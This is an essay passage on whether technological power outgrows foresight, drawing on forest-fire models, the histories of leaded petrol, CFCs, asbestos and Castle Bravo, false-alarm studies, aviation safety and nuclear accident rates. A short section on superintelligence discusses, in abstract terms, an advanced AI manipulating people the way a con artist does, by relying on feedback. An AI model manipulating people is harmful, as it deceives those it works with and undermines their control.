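Accurate predictions can make a system more fragile when something unpredicted happens. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle showed this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) with a model of the same name. It describes a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark burns any tree it hits and every tree connected to that one. The planner knows where sparks are likely and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

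A dense forest planted at random burns almost completely because nearly all the trees are connected. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each where it would most increase the expected number of survivors. This produced dense blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, and on average more than 90% of the grid still held trees after a spark. The firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were common, leaving large blocks where they were rare.

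In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derived a formula for the best size of the blocks of forest between firebreaks. Blocks should be four times as large where sparks are eight times rarer. Suppose a forest has a dry western half, where eight in nine sparks land, and a damp eastern half. A planner who follows the formula might use blocks of 1 hectare in the west and 4 hectares in the east. A planner who ignored the forecast of where sparks would land could use the same total length of firebreak to divide the whole forest into blocks of 1.78 hectares.

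| Where sparks land | Average fire, tuned forest | Average fire, even forest |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in nine in the west, as expected | 1.33 ha | 1.78 ha |
| Equally in both halves | 2.50 ha | 1.78 ha |
| Eight in nine in the east | 3.67 ha | 1.78 ha |

The tuned forest does better while the forecast is right and much worse when it is wrong. It is sensitive to small mistakes, since a single tree growing in a firebreak can join two blocks. Carlson and Doyle found that fire sizes in tuned forests follow a power law, so very large fires are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and they can occur even when the sparks land as expected. The planner knew about that risk and accepted it, so such a fire would be an unheeded consequence rather than an unforeseen one.

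The model supports the thesis in a limited way. As designers remove the failures they expect, unexpected failures make up a larger share of those that remain, even if total losses fall. Total losses rise only if conditions change enough, or designers make enough mistakes, to outweigh the gains from tuning.

Planners can also choose to tune less. Newman and colleagues had their planner weigh large losses heavily. In one simulated forest, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with an even heavier weight, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They expected such forests to cope better with design errors and changed spark patterns, but did not test this. They warned that caution could reduce yield more in other systems, and Carlson and Doyle stressed that their forest model did not realistically represent any particular forest.

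### Acting without a long forecast

Actors also need to predict only what matters to them. A bridge engineer must know whether the bridge will stand, but not where each raindrop will run off it. Most of the 1,313,400 groups of three parts in a 200-part machine do not matter either. But it is difficult to know in advance what is safe to ignore. For decades, makers of CFC coolants did not know that the ozone layer was relevant to their product. Carlson and Doyle point out that it is hard to predict which details are important in highly tuned systems.

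Feedback reduces the need for prediction by letting actors observe results and correct their course. If an error doubles every two days, bringing it back to its original size once a day keeps it from ever growing by more than about 41%, while waiting 20 days lets it grow about a thousandfold. Feedback works well when actors can detect an error quickly and undo it, but badly against the irreversible effects that worried Jonas and in Perrow's tightly coupled systems, where a disturbance spreads before anyone can respond.

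Modular design reduces the number of interactions that designers have to check. A system of 200 parts has 19,900 pairs of parts that could interact. If the parts are divided into 20 modules of ten, and each module affects the others only through a single connection, there are 45 pairs to check within each module, or 900 in all, and another 190 between modules. That brings the total down to 1,090. Csete and Doyle argue in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* that advanced technologies and living organisms have both developed modular structures and layers of feedback because they need to survive in uncertain environments.

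These protections have drawbacks. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that the complexity engineers add for robustness can create new weaknesses, much as Perrow said of safety devices. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proves for one class of networks that designers cannot maximise robustness and performance together. A module protects the rest of the system only if it has no hidden connections to it. On the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, oil crossed between compartments that the designers had meant to keep separate.

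Large-scale averages are often predictable even when details are not. According to Bauer and colleagues, small-scale weather events can be predicted at most hours to days ahead, large-scale weather patterns about a month ahead, and unusual patterns in the global circulation about a season ahead. Averages are less useful when one rare event can outweigh everything else, as with the catastrophes that worried Beck.

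### Would a superintelligence escape these limits?

The same arguments come up in debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some people argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligence, because reasoning cannot make up for measurements that nobody can take. They add that if the brain amplifies tiny disturbances, human behaviour might be partly unpredictable, and people would then be harder to manipulate.

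Their critics mostly accept that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but doubt that this would limit its power much. They argue that it could choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable details, or watch what happens and keep adjusting. A human con artist, for example, can manipulate a victim without predicting the victim's every thought.

The critics are right that an agent can be powerful without long-range prediction. But this is also a reason to expect power to outgrow foresight, since an agent that relies on feedback can become more powerful without predicting more. Feedback also protects only what the agent monitors. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees while the boiler fills the house with carbon monoxide, because it measures only temperature.

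### When does the lag follow?

Foresight must fall behind power when three conditions hold. First, important effects depend on the fine details of a chaotic system, or on many parts that can all affect one another. Second, nobody can detect and reverse the damage in time. Third, power grows in a way that makes prediction harder, for example by connecting systems that used to be separate or by tuning them more closely to expected conditions. Without the third condition, foresight may be limited, but it need not fall further behind power.

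Many kinds of power do not meet these conditions. A factory that buys a stronger motor for a stand-alone machine gains power but adds hardly any new interactions to predict. A ship's pilot can steer through turbulent water without forecasting every eddy, because the pilot can see the ship drift and correct its course.

Foresight can also lag when none of the formal arguments applies. Once chemists looked into how CFCs damage the ozone layer, they explained it with a short series of reactions, so the delay was not due to chaos or a vast number of combinations.

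## Were the great technological harms unforeseen or ignored?

People who think power has outgrown foresight usually point to disasters such as leaded petrol, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), global warming and the Castle Bravo bomb test. Whether these disasters support the thesis depends on who predicted the harm, when and on what evidence, and on what those in charge did next. The answers can differ even within a single case.

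### Two inventions by one chemist

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop engine "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead stopped it. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee trace warnings about leaded petrol to 1922 in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. That year a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered the effects on public health. Midgley replied that it had given them "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data.

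General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve the results before publication. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of one another, and another 35 fell seriously ill. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau reported that the additive posed no risk to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

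The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of public sales would already have revealed some poisonings if the product were dangerous. Few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation was paying him as a consultant. A week earlier, he had privately told the Public Health Service that he shared its scientists' concerns but feared that restrictions would halt progress.

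A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory hands. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep investigating, which it never did. For the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how the industry financed scientists who were willing to support it. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, when its cars were emitting some 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

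Henderson and his allies feared poisoning that a doctor could recognise. In the 1970s, Needleman and other researchers showed that amounts of lead too small to cause symptoms permanently harm children's intelligence. This harm was unforeseen, but the studies the committee had asked for might have revealed it decades earlier.

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants around 1930. Refrigerators at the time used gases that were toxic or flammable, and he inhaled some of the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither. Nobody in 1930 knew that chlorine could destroy ozone, and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in the air, so the danger was about as unforeseeable as real dangers get.

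In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They based this on laboratory chemistry, since nobody had observed any ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the theory and other uses continued. Official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

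The following year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which make chlorine far more destructive over the pole. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but nobody had predicted a hole. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

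### Asbestos and carbon dioxide

A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers' lungs. By 1918 American and Canadian life insurers were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 two British government investigators reported that about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined had scarred lungs. Britain responded with dust controls the next year, but these applied mainly to factories making asbestos products, not to the many people who later installed or removed them. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. World production still kept rising until the late 1970s, and Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

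People can sometimes avoid the worst consequence of a technology without predicting it. The early inspectors did not foresee mesothelioma, which typically appears several decades after exposure to asbestos, but a government that had acted fully on the evidence of scarred lungs would also have prevented most of the cancers.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass put the figure at 3.6 degrees (Kunnas, 2022, *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary”*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is now 3 degrees. American government advisers warned President Johnson about the problem in 1965, and scientists at the oil company Exxon made largely accurate forecasts from the late 1970s. Annual emissions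 have nearly doubled since the late 1970s.

Arrhenius's physics was sound, but he underestimated how much fuel people would burn. He expected coal burning to take centuries to have a noticeable effect, and he thought a warmer climate would be welcome. Industry grew much faster than he expected, and carbon dioxide levels are now more than 50% higher than before industrialisation. His mistake fits von Neumann's view that the social effects of technology are harder to predict than the physical ones.

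### A bomb two and a half times too strong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and assumed that lithium-7, about 60% of the total, would do almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons inside the bomb split lithium-7 too, which produced much more tritium.

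The unexpectedly high yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of prediction by experts who had a large budget and every reason to get the answer right. The designers could have foreseen it, because physicists already had laboratory sources of neutrons fast enough to reveal the reaction, but they did not know that their assumption about lithium-7 needed checking.

A second cause of the fallout was the commanders' decision to go ahead even though forecasters had reported, some hours before the test, that the winds were becoming less favourable. They had not evacuated the nearest inhabited atolls, although the navy had done so before the 1946 tests. Radioactive ash fell on more than 200 islanders, whom the navy removed two or three days later, and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

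### What the sorting changes

| Harm | First clear warning | Response | Kind of consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead poisoning from petrol | 1922 | Decades of growing sales | Unheeded |
| Symptomless harm to children from lead | 1970s | Gradual phase-out | Unforeseen in the 1920s |
| Lung scarring from asbestos | 1898 | Limited controls from 1931 | Unheeded |
| Mesothelioma | 1960 | Bans over the following decades | Unforeseen, later unheeded |
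| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 | Spray bans, then a treaty | Unforeseeable in 1930, later partly heeded |
| Antarctic ozone hole | None | Treaty within about two years | Unforeseen |
| Warming from carbon dioxide | 1896 | Rising emissions | Unheeded |
| Castle Bravo's yield | None | None possible in time | Unforeseen |
| Castle Bravo's fallout | Hours before the test | Test went ahead | Partly unheeded |

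CFCs and Castle Bravo provide most of the evidence for limits on prediction. The other cases mainly show the harm that results when the people who profit from a product also control the research on it, or when the people at risk have no say. If the main problem is ignored warnings, better forecasts may achieve little unless somebody has both the power and a reason to act on them.

However, unforeseen and ignored harms are not fully separate. Henderson could not say how many people leaded petrol would harm, and a more precise forecast would have been harder to dismiss. Uncertainty gives people who want to keep using a technology an excuse to do so. They can also prolong the uncertainty, as the Public Health Service did when it failed to follow up the committee's study. The symptomless harm to children then went unnoticed for decades, partly because officials had ignored the earlier warning.

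### Late lessons

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of such histories. The first volume, published in 2001, covered 14 cases, including asbestos and CFCs, and drew 12 lessons. Two of these were to look for blind spots in scientific knowledge and to act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for certainty. The second volume added leaded petrol, mercury pollution, tobacco smoke and many others. In most of the cases, somebody gave an early warning but no preventive action followed.

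In its preface to the first volume, the Agency emphasised a lack of political will to reduce hazards when costs and benefits conflicted. In the concluding chapter of the second volume, it pointed out that a few people often made decisions on behalf of many, that institutions had no way to respond to warnings, and that market prices left out many of the costs.

Some of the histories also include unforeseen harms. The Japanese chemical company Chisso knew it was discharging methylmercury into Minamata Bay, where it poisoned people who ate the fish. But doctors at first overlooked the harm to unborn children because they believed methylmercury could not cross the placenta.

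The volumes cannot show how often harms come with warnings. The editors were looking for lessons from early warnings, so they had little reason to include a harm nobody had predicted. They also chose authors who had been closely involved with their subjects, which made them well informed but may have inclined them to side with the people who gave the warnings. Needleman, for example, was both a historian of leaded petrol and one of its leading scientific critics.

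### How many alarms were false?

A collection of ignored warnings that proved right provides no evidence about warnings that proved wrong. The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had taken precautions against a harmless product, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume. They compiled 88 alleged examples, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

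They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For each case they consulted reviews by international scientific bodies first, then national ones, and searched the journals themselves if neither was available.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
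| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Critics had also listed ozone loss and global warming as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concluded that genuine false alarms are "few and far between".

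The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. After a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base, killing one of them, several theories about flu cycles suggested that a deadly epidemic was coming. The government planned to vaccinate everyone and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. Others rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long if the epidemic came.

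Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the original version of the study for calling many highly uncertain risks "real". He objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured facts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

Their standard of proof also affects the count. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless, so some of the 32 uncertain cases are probably false alarms that nobody has yet disproved. Of the 32 other cases, which were classified as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. On the scientific evidence, mobile phones may now belong with the false alarms. The Agency itself warned about phones and head cancers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found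 that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

The study is about whether governments regulate too much, not how well people predict harm. The warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but it does not count as a regulatory false alarm because governments never restricted the vaccine over it. A fair test of foresight would include it, along with every other mistaken warning that officials sensibly ignored.

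### Hindsight and missing cases

Suppose companies introduce 1,000 new products, and 20 of them are seriously harmful. Experts warned about 18 of the harmful products and 100 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies the 20 disasters will find that experts predicted 90% of them, and may wonder why nobody listened. But an official who received all 118 warnings would have seen only about 15% of them come true. The engineers who overlooked the warning from Davis-Besse were in a similar position.

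Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a warning. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the first *Late lessons* volume included cases in which people ignored even "loud and late" warnings. Fischhoff's result suggests that some of those warnings may have seemed less clear at the time than they do now.

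Prevented disasters rarely enter the record. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites United Nations estimates that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts, but nobody can name the people who were spared. A list of famous disasters makes foresight look worse than it is because it omits most of the cases where prediction worked.

Lists of famous cases also leave out harms that nobody has noticed yet, which makes foresight look better than it is. In 1970 no list of technological disasters would have included CFCs, although the damage had already begun. These omissions skew the record in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so famous cases cannot show what share of harms were unforeseen.

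### The gap in chemical testing

Counting which substances scientists have and have not tested avoids some of these problems, because the count includes substances that have caused no known harm. In 2022 Linn Persson and 13 colleagues concluded that people are producing and releasing new chemicals and materials faster than they can assess and monitor them. Their finding is the strongest direct evidence that power is outgrowing foresight.

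According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary boundaries* (2022), about 350,000 types of manufactured chemical are on the world market. Production has risen fiftyfold since 1950, and forecasters expect it to triple by 2050. Testing is incomplete even in Europe, which has some of the strictest rules. Of more than 20,000 substances registered under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, only 19% have data on every major area of health concern.

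Persson and colleagues presented their finding as evidence that humanity had crossed a "planetary boundary", a limit beyond which people risk destabilising the Earth's natural systems. Kunnas objects that they measured how well chemical screening keeps up with new chemicals, which is a limit of society rather than of the planet. The objection makes their finding less useful for judging the state of the planet but more relevant to the thesis, which is about this kind of shortfall in society.

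Still, the figures do not show how fast the gap is growing. Production measures volume, which can rise fiftyfold without adding any new substances to test. A proper measure would compare the number of chemicals entering use each year with the number that scientists finish assessing. Counts of all known chemicals can also mislead. *Chemistry must respond to the crisis of transgression of planetary boundaries* gives a total of around 200 million, with some 10 million more each year, but chemists have made many of them only in amounts under a gram.

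An untested chemical may also be harmless, and much of the ignorance about chemicals is by choice. REACH requires fewer studies of substances that companies make in small amounts, and companies keep some safety data confidential. Governments could reduce this ignorance by paying for more tests or requiring companies to publish their results.

In July 2026, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues returned to the problem in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*. They count more than 350,000 registered chemicals and report that regulators still mostly assess one substance at a time, often after evidence of harm has appeared. But they reject the version of the boundary that other scientists adopted in 2023, which allows no release of any substance that scientists have not fully characterised. The team, which includes several of Persson's original co-authors, considers that limit unattainable and undesirable,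 since societies depend on many of these products. A limit of zero also cannot be used to track whether the problem is getting better or worse.

Mixtures make the task much larger, because 350,000 chemicals form about 61 billion pairs. Jahnke and colleagues propose sampling water, soil or wildlife and testing how the chemicals in each sample together affect living cells. One test can cover hundreds or thousands of substances, including some that nobody has identified. This method could detect a dangerous mixture before the damage becomes severe, but only after the chemicals have entered the environment.

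## Do complex technologies grow safer with experience?

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993) thought it was usually good enough to discover a danger after the fact, as Jahnke and colleagues' tests would. If people correct mistakes faster than technology creates new ones, harm can shrink while power grows, even if nobody gets better at prediction. This is probably the most serious objection to the thesis, and the record of commercial aviation seems to support it.

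### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky criticised a policy he called "trial without error", which forbids people to try anything until they have shown it is harmless. He objected that the same activity often brings both danger and safety. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting down, but regular running lowers the overall risk, so avoiding it would leave the jogger less safe. He also argued that many dangers are discovered only through use, so a ban imposed because the dangers are unknown also keeps people from discovering them.

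Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, guarding against particular dangers in advance, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. Suppose a town will suffer one of ten possible disasters but can't tell which. If it splits its budget equally among ten special defences, it wastes nine-tenths of the money, whereas a good hospital and a reserve fund would help with most of the disasters. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger reliably and know how to prevent it, but otherwise preferred resilience. Like Jonas, he had a low opinion of prediction, but he gave nearly the opposite advice.

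The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980, in an article against nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only when there is good reason to expect small errors. Wildavsky recommended many small trials partly to keep the errors small. But someone still has to predict how bad the worst error could be, even if not what form it will take, and the inventors of CFCs could not have done that in 1930.

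### Fatal accidents since the first jets

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing data reported by Werfelman in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. The rate has kept falling. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), publishes five-year averages that include turboprops, and Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives yearly figures for jets.

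| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Over 35 | Werfelman |
| 1969 | Under 5 | Werfelman |
| 2012–2016 | 0.29 | IATA |
| 2021–2025 | 0.18 | IATA |
| 2024 | 0.12 | Airbus |
| 2025 | 0.09 | Airbus |

Airbus leaves out Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the 2025 rate to about 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights. With that crash included, there were four fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, compared with the more than 1,200 that would have occurred at the 1959 rate.

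The number of crashes has fallen as well as the rate. This matters because the claim is that unforeseen harms grow in number, and with traffic growing, the number of crashes could have risen even as the rate fell. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds about half as many fatal accidents in the ten years to 2025 as in the ten years before, although departures rose by 22%. Deaths vary much more from year to year. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, twice the five-year average, and two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of them.

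### What high-reliability organisations do

Perrow had classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, so their safety needed explaining. From the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few disasters. The psychologist Karl Weick helped to develop the theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes the test that Roberts proposed, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

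The group's best-known case was the American aircraft carrier, where jets land about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. At least three people, overseen by a senior officer, control the setting of the cables that stop a landing plane. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. In quiet periods the crew follow the chain of command, but when the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Perrow had doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, and the researchers thought carriers managed it by switching between the two.

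Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, hand aircraft from one sector to the next by set procedures and keep them well apart. When traffic is heavy, colleagues often stand behind a controller and look for conflicts the controller may have missed.

Weick and his colleagues credited such organisations with worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching operations closely, preparing to recover from surprises and deferring to expertise rather than rank. They retold the story of a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The carrier's planes went to bases on shore until the crew found the tool, and the next day the ship's officers commended the sailor at a ceremony.

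### Close calls with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this theory with Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the American military handled nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, even though the armed forces should have been a good case for the high-reliability researchers. They had money, discipline, layers of backup and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war.

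During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to warn of missile attacks. The bomber was there partly to prevent false alarms, by checking that the station still existed if communications failed. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would have in a Soviet attack, and could have mistaken the accident for one.

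Sagan's close calls fit Perrow's theory well, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that they can be read as evidence of either luck or good defences. With 20 such incidents, the chance of avoiding disaster every time would be 12% if each had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, and 82% if each had a 1 in 100 chance. The absence of a disaster therefore favours good defences over luck, but not by enough to rule out luck.

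His findings about learning are harder to dismiss. They show how an organisation can survive many close calls without learning much from them. Officers had reason to hide mistakes that could end their careers, secrecy kept lessons from reaching other units, and official reports often played down what had happened.

### Leveson's objection to both schools

Leveson and colleagues argue that the high-reliability researchers chose to study systems that were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers separated aircraft and sectors, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. These successes support Perrow's advice to loosen coupling more than they refute his theory.

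The practices may also be hard to copy. A sailor can safely abort a landing on a carrier because the sky around it is usually fairly empty, but pilots who have abandoned a landing at a busy airport have nearly hit aircraft taking off from another runway. Carrier crews also work with slowly changing equipment that they know thoroughly. The space shuttle was very different, and Dulac and colleagues report that at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers allowing the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems. They add that Roberts's test is too easy to pass, since one could count every second of a dangerous activity as a disaster avoided.

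Leveson and colleagues also fault Perrow for grouping whole industries together, even though engineers can choose how complex or tightly coupled to make each design. They note that aircraft have few accidents, while mining, which he placed much lower on his grid, has long been dangerous. This comparison is a rough test, because his theory covers only system accidents. They argue more persuasively that he treated backups as almost the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also use less dangerous materials or remove unnecessary connections, which makes a system simpler.

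"Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations" argues that normal accident theory and research on high reliability organizations both confuse reliability with safety. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed, probably because its software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines during descent. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

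Their alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. For each condition, they identify who enforces it, what information the enforcers receive and how their understanding of the situation could become wrong. The team applied STAMP to NASA's plans for new crewed missions. In their simulation, rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2% and made the design much less safe. This simulated result doesn't show that organisations using STAMP have fewer accidents. The method also requires analysts to know which conditions matter, which the makers of CFCs did not.

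### Why tests could not have shown it

Air traffic control may be loosely coupled, but a jet in flight has little slack. Jets still rarely fail. The sociologist John Downer, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), argues that the aviation industry achieved this in a way that few others could copy. American regulators expect each safety-critical system in a new airliner to average at least a billion hours between failures. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) points out that a single test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show this. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how the whole will behave, but a calculation about such rare failures can be wrong because nobody thought to include some rare condition.

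The forecasts have mostly been accurate anyway. Downer attributes this to experience more than to the tests. Manufacturers investigate failures in great detail, correct the design and change little else, so the next model resembles the last. They adopted computerised controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Regulators can then judge a new airliner largely by its predecessors' records. This is real foresight, but people were harmed in the earlier crashes that made it possible, and it covers only aircraft that resemble the old ones.

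Downer contrasts ordinary airliners with Concorde, which had unusual wings, alloys and cruising altitude. Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, or 20 per million, and he concludes that it was roughly ten times less reliable than conventional jets. But one crash is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 110 per million. The lower figure would be better than the Boeing 727's record.

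### The roof of Aloha 243

Downer's main example of what tests can miss is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988 the Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The rushing air swept a flight attendant to her death, but the pilots landed the plane.

Engineers had believed this could not happen. Straps divided the metal skin into small panels so that a crack would stop at a strap and the skin would flap open, letting the air out safely. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts how Boeing had tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section. Boeing had also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times without producing major cracks, and the Aloha plane had made only 89,680 flights. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, while the plane was 19 years old and salty moisture had seeped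 into its badly glued joints. Tiny cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer first called such failures "epistemic accidents" and later "rational accidents", because they come from beliefs that were reasonable and well tested but wrong. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, they don't depend on an unlucky combination of small failures, so the same fault is likely to bring down similar aircraft until engineers find it. When they do, they learn something new.

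In the official record, the Aloha accident looks more foreseeable than Downer suggests. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the American accident investigators, attributes the accident mainly to the airline's maintenance. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, an account by the aviation regulator, operators had reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing had stopped using the design in 1972. By 1987 cracks had appeared in several joints. Boeing recommended inspecting all of them, but the FAA required inspections of only the pair most likely to crack, and a different joint failed. A passenger noticed a crack while boarding but did not tell the crew.

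The FAA adds that people knew about the cracking without fully understanding what it implied. They therefore did not heed the corrosion and cracks, and they did not foresee that the cracks would suddenly join and defeat the straps. Regulators responded with corrosion programmes and stricter fatigue testing, but in 2011 cracks along a joint still opened a five-foot hole in a Southwest Airlines 737, though everyone survived.

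### Have nuclear accidents become rarer?

Downer doubts that reactor designers can learn in the same way, because the world had only about 400 reactors in 2011, of many different designs. If a manufacturer predicted one meltdown per million reactor-years, 400 identical reactors would have to run for about 7,500 years without a meltdown to confirm the prediction with 95% confidence. The historical estimates he cites range from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, partly because analysts disagree about whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, counts as one meltdown or three.

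Whether nuclear power has become safer depends on the measure. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2016), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s, dropping sharply after Chernobyl to about 0.003 per reactor per year. The median cost also fell after Three Mile Island, to less than a third of its earlier level. But the costliest accidents became much worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

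In their model of the later accidents, between a quarter and a third of those that exceed any given cost also exceed ten times that cost. Accidents that are ten times as costly but a quarter as frequent add more to the expected total cost, so the rarest disasters account for most of it. A long run of cheaper accidents is therefore weak evidence about whether expected harm has fallen.

Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting (2016) counted only core melts and estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no sign that the industry was learning from its accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque estimated that Fukushima alone made a meltdown somewhere in the following year ten times as likely. If one event can change an estimate that much, the estimate can't show whether the risk is rising or falling.

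These results conflict less than they appear to. Small accidents are common enough for operators to learn from, and they have become rarer, but meltdowns happen too seldom for anyone to tell whether their rate has fallen too.

### When people can learn from failure

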